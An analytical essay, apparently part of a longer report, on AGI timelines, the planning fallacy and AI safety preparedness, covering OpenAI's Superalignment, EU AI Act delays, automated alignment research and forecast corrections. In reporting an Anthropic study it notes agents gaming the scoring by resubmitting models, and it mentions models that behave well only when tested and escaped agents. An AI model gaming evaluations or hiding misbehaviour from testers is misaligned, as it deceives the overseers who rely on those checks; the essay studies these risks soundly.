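In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. The company formed a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years.

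The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale. That required three things:

1. a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge
2. a way to check the trained model, both by searching for bad behavior and by examining its internal workings
3. a test of the whole process on models that the team had deliberately made misaligned.

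In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he wanted to automate safety research because, if AI began improving very quickly, the research could keep up only with automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and didn't guarantee success. It believed superintelligence could arrive that decade. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, that would be 6.5 years after the launch, so the plan would still finish in time with a ratio of delay factors up to 6.5/4, or about 1.6. That is just enough to cover a delay like the thesis students', provided superintelligence didn't come early.

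The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never came close to getting the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and one source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled for computing power.

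OpenAI gave a different account to US senators, saying it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Both accounts could be true if other teams used the computing power. However, "safety-related research" is broader than the 2023 pledge, which concerned superintelligence and was in addition to existing work to make current products safer.

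Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research division, so the work didn't necessarily stop when the team did. But the original program, like Ford's robotaxis, has no delay factor because it ended before reaching its goal. The four-year deadline falls in July 2027, and other teams or companies could still solve the problem by then.

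In January 2026, with 18 months of the original four years left, Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that aligning superintelligence was still an unsolved problem but that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Anthropic's models had improved greatly during 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. But people could still read and understand what those models did, and he expected that many current methods would no longer work the same way once people couldn't. His team had also spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and had made little progress without knowing why, a kind of setback that planners seldom allow for in a schedule.

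### Misjudged duration or low priority

A program can finish late because its planners underestimated the work or because it didn't get the resources they planned on. Kahn's sources suggest that Superalignment lacked the planned resources. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. This figure is second-hand, and the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so the percentages may not be comparable. But if a team gets a tenth of the resources in its plan, and progress is proportional to resources, a four-year program takes 40 years, far longer than any delay factor from the research on planning would predict.

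A program is just as late whether it was neglected or badly planned, so the cause doesn't change the margin, but it does matter for predicting whether the delay will last. Managers can give safety more chips next month, but they can't make a scientific problem easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, a frightening incident could shorten the delay by making companies and governments try harder.

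Events at OpenAI in 2026 don't show clearly whether it was trying harder on safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that David Robinson, whom it calls OpenAI's head of safety, left over the company's culture and approach to safety (*Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*). He argued that developers need new science before they build much more capable systems.

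The same report says that in September an OpenAI representative blamed that year's incidents partly on a lack of measures for detecting misalignment and partly on models advancing faster than expected. This combination shrinks the margin fastest, because the delay factor is above 1 for the safeguards and below 1 for the models.

### Postponed rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave companies two or three years to prepare for its rules on "high-risk" AI. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

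| High-risk AI | Original deadline | New deadline | Delay factor, counted from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 | 1.7 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 1.3 |

These factors are close to the thesis students' 1.6, and they will rise if lawmakers postpone the rules again. *AI 2027* has had a delay factor of 1.1 to 1.5 so far. Dividing the European factors by that range gives ratios between 0.9 and 1.5, which fall on both sides of the 1.2 limit in the example.

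The postponement was partly an ordinary project delay, because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for how companies can comply. But lawmakers also wanted to reduce the burden on business, and changing a rule isn't the same as misjudging how long it takes to prepare.

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models matter more for AGI than the high-risk rules do, and they began on schedule in August 2025. They include assessing severe risks from the most capable models. So the European case shows that AI regulation can slip by as much as other projects, but not that the rules most relevant to AGI slip more than AGI does.

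### Automated alignment research

Leike's hope that AI would do much of the safety research is the strongest reason to think that safety could keep up. Chen and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea at Anthropic in 2026. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and being tricked into helping with something harmful. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to train that failure out of a small model with about two to seven billion parameters.

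Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

For each of three to five safety benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

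(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore had to improve results on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

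For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for more tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. For example, in two comparison runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200 at the rate the study paid. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

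The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds. People submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which favors lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on other abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Another experiment was closer to the situation that matters, in which an AI has to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before that version had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, which makes the comparison more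 favorable to Sonnet.

All of these failures already had tests. An agent can't make measured progress on a failure that nobody has discovered, or on one so rare that tests seldom reveal it. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more determined to score well could tamper with the scoring.

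The effect of automation on the margin depends on whether it also speeds up AGI. If AI makes both kinds of research twice as fast, the waits in the example fall from 6 and 5 years to 3 and 2.5, and the margin falls from a year to six months.

A later AGI date also helps less if safety depends on automated research. Suppose AI becomes able to do this research *g* years before AGI, and the research then takes *w* years. The margin is *g* − *w*, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A delay adds time for automated research only if it increases *g*. If AI progress stalls for five years before AI can do this research, then resumes at its old speed, there are five more years for human safety research but no extra time for automated research.

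### Work that takes years in sequence

Automation helps most when many researchers can work at the same time, but some safety work has to happen in order. Researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and auditors can't check a company against a standard until someone has written it.

Suppose a program contains 3 years of work that must happen in sequence and 10 team-years that any number of teams can share. With *n* teams, it takes

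3 + 10/*n* years.

Five teams need 5 years and 20 teams need 3.5, but no number of teams can finish in less than 3. If AGI is 6 years away and the program starts 2 years late, ten teams can still finish in time. If it starts more than 3 years late, adding teams won't be enough. Giving sequential work low priority today therefore does lasting damage, even if companies later spend heavily to catch up.

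Chen and colleagues' experiments were quick enough for agents to try many ideas, but harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each of 150 tests took three days, five agents would need 90 days instead of two days. More machines could run the tests in parallel, but only if the agents didn't need one test's result to design the next. The researchers suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that fewer slow ones are needed.

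Nobody knows how much alignment research has to happen in sequence. Leike expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements, which would let people improve safeguards along the way. He also warns that AI research may speed up so much that little time is left to align superintelligence. A shortage of time would affect sequential work most, because faster AI can't shorten the wait for people to agree or for a long trial to finish.

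### Safety problems that delay AI

The arithmetic above treats the two delays as separate, but an unsolved safety problem can also delay AI. If every company refused to build AGI until the safeguards were ready, AGI couldn't arrive before them. The pauses of 2026 were a weak form of such a refusal.

Those pauses were short compared with the delay that would be needed. In the example where readiness takes twice as long as planned, AGI comes 2.2 years too soon. To close that gap, every leading company would have to lose about 32 times as long as the 25 days that OpenAI lost.

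Companies also pause only for problems they notice. Escaped agents leave traces on other people's computers, but a developer has no reason to stop work on a model that behaves well whenever people test it. Safety problems are therefore most likely to delay AGI when they are easy to see. The hardest alignment problems, where people can no longer tell whether an AI's work is sound, may not delay it at all.

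## How a later median changes the chance of early AGI

A later median doesn't determine how much less likely early AGI has become. Anyone who wants safeguards in place on time needs to know the chance that AGI arrives within the next few years. Two corrections for the planning fallacy can move a forecast's median by the same amount but leave very different chances of early AGI.

### One forecast, corrected in different ways

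Suppose a forecast follows a lognormal curve with a median of 5 years and a standard deviation of 0.9 on the scale of natural logarithms. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The chance of AGI within *t* years is then

*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/5) / 0.9),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. For three years, ln(3/5) is −0.51, dividing by 0.9 gives −0.57, and 29% of the curve lies below that.

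Multiplying every possible wait by *k* changes the chance of AGI within *t* years from *F*(*t*) to *F*(*t*/*k*). For example, if waits double, the chance of AGI within three years becomes the original chance of AGI within 18 months, which was 9%. Adding *c* years to every wait instead changes the chance to *F*(*t* − *c*). Adding three years therefore reduces the chance of AGI within three years to *F*(0), the original chance of AGI with no wait, which is 0%.

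| Correction | Median (years) | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 29% | 78% |
| Multiply every wait by 1.6 | 8.0 | 14% | 60% |
| Add three years to every wait | 8.0 | 0% | 65% |
| Double every wait | 10.0 | 9% | 50% |
| Even odds on no delay and doubling | 7.1 | 19% | 64% |
| Even odds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 | 7.1 | 25% | 61% |
| Double the median but keep the 3-year chance | 10.0 | 29% | 50% |

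Multiplying by the thesis students' delay factor and adding three years both give a median of 8 years. But multiplying leaves a 14% chance of AGI within three years, while adding three years to every date rules it out. The research on planning can't justify that certainty. A fixed addition, such as the three years Kokotajlo suggested in 2023, can be a reasonable adjustment to a median, but not to the whole distribution.

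A forecaster can double the median and keep the 29% chance of AGI within three years by widening the whole curve, but the standard deviation has to rise from 0.9 to about 2.1. The middle 80% of the forecast then runs from eight months to 150 years, and the chance of AGI within one year rises from 4% to 14%. Few people whose median has moved later would accept that forecast. They could instead leave the first three years unchanged and stretch only the rest of the curve, which makes sense for someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or turn out to lack something important.

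### Which version the planning fallacy supports

Most AGI forecasts mix imagined steps with measured trends, so forecasters can't be sure how much of the planning fallacy remains in their own. If *w* is the chance that the correction applies, the chance of AGI within *t* years becomes

(1 − *w*) × *F*(*t*) + *w* × *F*(*t*/*k*).

With a delay factor of 2, the chance of AGI within three years is 24% if *w* is 0.25, 19% if it is 0.5 and 13% if it is 0.8. This weighting is an inference from the evidence on steps and trends, and nobody has tested it on AGI forecasts.

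The effect also depends on which scenarios make up the early probability. If 20 of the 29 percentage points come from extending a trend and nine from imagining how a company might reach AGI, doubling only the waits in the imagined scenarios cuts those nine points to about three, for a total of 23%. If the split is reversed, the total falls to 15%.

Unknowns are a reason to widen the forecast as well as to move it later. Todd found that nearly every group of forecasters had underestimated recent progress, which supports putting more weight on early dates. Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, which supports putting more weight on late ones. If the forecaster who gives even odds to doubling also raises the standard deviation from 0.9 to 1.2, the chance of AGI within three years goes back up from 19% to 25%. That is only four points lower than in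 the original forecast, even though the median is two years later. Both standard deviations are judgments.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it within a narrow range of dates has to assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although if they are equals, the other person should see it more clearly about half the time.

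Many people in the disagreement are known for a particular year, but their forecasts also cover a wide range of years. The essay uses Kokotajlo as an example. The most likely year in his forecast at the time was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by then.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
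| 10% chance by | 2027 | About 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | After 2050 | About 2126 |

Ord's median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but the date by which he gives a 10% chance is only about two years later. They forecast different milestones, so the gap only partly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will progress. But a government that needs to be ready for anything with a 10% chance would have nearly the same deadline under both forecasts.

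Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms. AGI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that assumes the most likely term would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Ord warns against two misuses of this uncertainty. A minister who hears that many dates are credible may pick the most convenient one, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't. Others may decide to wait until the date is clearer. Ord thinks it probably won't become clear until the events are already happening, when there will only be time for crude responses.

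Broad timelines also favor some slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A project that needs *t* years and is worthless if AGI comes first keeps 1 − *F*(*t*) of its value, where *F*(*t*) is the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years. In the example forecast, a five-year project keeps 50% of its value with no correction, 64% with a 50% chance that every wait doubles, and 78% if every wait doubles. To match work that has an immediate effect, the project has to be worth twice as much with no correction and about 1.3 times as much if every wait doubles.

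Ord gives examples from his own career. In 2009 he helped start Giving What We Can, which has since grown to more than 10,000 people who pledge part of their income to charity. He also nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close. These cases are weak evidence, since he chose successes and already knew that AGI hadn't interrupted them. More generally, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

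### If work for short timelines meets a late AGI

In a LessWrong reply to *Broad Timelines* that another commenter attributes to Greenblatt, a reader accepts Ord's broad forecast but argues that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks effort achieves more in those scenarios because fewer people are working on them, the world will have changed less by then, and the danger is greater.

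His most useful point for planning is that work aimed at short timelines usually keeps much of its value if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines keeps less if AGI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI agents may lead to better methods later, but a training program for researchers is of little use if AGI arrives before they graduate.

The effect of this difference is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the chance of early AGI, and let work that is aimed at the right scenario be worth 1. If short-timeline work keeps a share *s* of that value when AGI is late, and long-timeline work keeps a share *l* when AGI is early, short-timeline work is better when

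*q*(1 − *l*) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.3 (guesses for illustration), short-timeline work is the better choice only if *q* is above 22%. The uncorrected forecast (29%) and the widened one (25%) both favor short-timeline work, while even odds without the widening (19%) favor long-timeline work. But if short-timeline work keeps 90% of its value instead of 80%, the threshold drops to 12.5%, and among the forecasts that multiply waits, only the one that doubles every wait favors long-timeline work. The choice can depend more on how well the work carries over than on the size of the planning-fallacy correction.

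Some readers disputed that short-timeline work does little harm if AGI is late. One objected that AI companies use the possibility of early AGI to justify taking the lead, and then speed up the whole field. Another, thinking of students, pointed out that someone can give up a career for a desperate attempt only once. In both cases *s* could be far below 0.8, or even negative.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that the best scenario to plan for depends on what a person can contribute. Researchers who already know the field can reduce the risk of an AI takeover most by planning for early dates. Donors may do more good by planning for around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the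 world that follows a successful transition should perhaps plan for even later dates.

The reasoning behind the 2035 date is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two team members separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover, and their estimates were about 30% and 50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The team calls the note rough and says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking.

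### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a more formal reason to work on early scenarios even when they are unlikely. If AI comes soon, only people already working on making it safe can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort than if AI comes late and many more people have had time to contribute.

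He supposes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by that total. He compares AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

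- the chance of AI soon compared with later, which he puts at 0.22
- how well people today can tell what work will be useful, at 1.5
- the total work that the later problem will receive compared with the soon one, at 10.

The product is 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario is about three times as valuable.

That model assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. A second model assumes that it does, and that both fields keep growing exponentially. In this model, a factor of 3 replaces the last two ratios, because the later problem had received about three times as much work as the earlier one by 2015. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models.

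The inputs are medians of five to eight guesses by researchers at one Oxford institute. The guesses varied widely. For example, those about the total work ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. Someone who used one researcher's numbers instead of the medians could confidently reach either conclusion, depending on the researcher.

The model can show the effect of a later forecast. In the example at the start of this section, doubling every wait cuts the odds of AGI within three years to a quarter of what they were. If Cotton-Barratt's odds of AI soon fell by the same proportion, his 3.3 would fall to 0.8, which would reverse his conclusion by putting the later problem slightly ahead. If there were only an even chance that the waits should be doubled, the figure would fall to 1.9 and his conclusion would still hold.

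### What it costs to prepare too early

Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare and it comes in 2050, they will only have paid early for experts, tests and monitoring that they would have wanted anyway.

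In its simplest form, the argument is that preparing is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *L* is the loss that preparation would prevent if AGI came early. If *L* is 20 times *C*, a chance above 5% is enough, and doubling every wait in the example doesn't change the decision. If *L* is only five times *C*, the limit is 20%. The original 29% then favors preparing, while the 19% from even odds falls just short.

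Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Early rules can impose costs that large companies can pay and startups can't, make it harder to publish models openly, and slow down the use of AI for defense. Some of the harm is invisible, because nobody can count the research that people never began. And since a catastrophe can make *L* as large as anyone likes, the inequality can justify almost any spending. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND study, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it. The argument is easy to assess on its own merits, but it isn't new evidence about costs.)

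Planning for early dates can also damage credibility. Ord notes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Under the example forecast, someone who simply announces AGI within three years will look wrong 71% of the time, even if the forecast is sound. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that too much confident talk of early AI would make it harder to draw attention to later dates, which were more likely.

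He also saw that the fear of embarrassment works in the other direction and may leave too few people preparing for early AI. If a scenario has a 1% chance and doesn't happen, it will usually seem in hindsight to have had no chance, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a mistake. Stating a probability instead of a year helps with both problems, though headline writers may still turn it into a year.

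Burnout can also outweigh the gain from working harder. Suppose one person does 30% more work than usual for three years and then has to stop, while a colleague keeps a normal pace. The colleague will have done more in total if AGI takes longer than 3.9 years. The chance of that is 61% under the uncorrected forecast and 85% if every waiting time in it is doubled. Working this hard can still be right for someone whose work matters much more if AGI comes early, but it is a bad general policy even without correcting for the planning fallacy.

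Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early AGI, but that AI safety specialists already focus heavily on that and may undervalue work that takes more than five years. His examples include new research fields, training students and foundational research. He also warns against tying plans too closely to the present. By 2035, different companies may lead the field and China may have built a strong chip industry, so agreements with today's leading laboratories may matter less.

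Models of how fast AI safety funders should spend show how uncertain the balance is. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They were spending at most 3% at the time. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a simpler model, which it describes as wrong, and put the best rate at no more than 5% even with an aggressive AGI timeline. Shorter timelines favor faster spending in both models, but the choice of model can change the best rate more than a few years' difference in the AGI date does.

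### When a later median should change a plan

A new median matters if it changes a probability enough to change the best choice. Sarma and colleagues similarly sort policies by how sensitive they are to timelines.

| Decision | What it mainly depends on | Effect of a later median |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Whether the early-arrival probability justifies the cost | Usually none, because the tests are cheap compared with the harm they could prevent |
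| Starting a five-year research program | The chance of finishing before AGI | Makes the program more attractive |
| Writing detailed rules for current AI methods | How long those methods will last | Makes waiting, or more general rules, more attractive |
| Paying for retraining and unemployment support | Job losses that people can observe | Little, although governments need years to build the capacity |

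For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. They see little practical difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030, and put more weight on how much closer informed forecasts have moved over the past five years. Moving the median from 2030 to 2045 would matter more because it would make many five-year projects worthwhile, though someone would still have to prepare for the remaining chance of early AGI.

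The effect of a later median on the chance of early AGI also depends on why the forecaster moved it. If a forecaster finds that AGI needs a step that nobody can complete in three years, early AGI has become less likely, and urgent work aimed at it can give way to slower work. If the forecaster has only applied a general correction for optimism, the early scenarios are still possible for the same reasons as before. A forecaster who has only become less certain may have both a later average date and a higher chance of early AGI.

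Plans also shouldn't change with every forecast revision. The AI Futures Project intends to update its forecasts about every three months. It pushed its dates back in 2025, then brought them forward in spring 2026. An evaluation team that closed after the first change would have been gone by the second, and hiring a new team takes longer than publishing a new forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for developments instead, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or taking over more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

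In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it depends on such an AI arriving in 2027 and has no fallback. He wants more time because he hasn't seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. Companies and governments could provide that time by slowing down, but a later median wouldn't, since it only estimates how long the wait will be.
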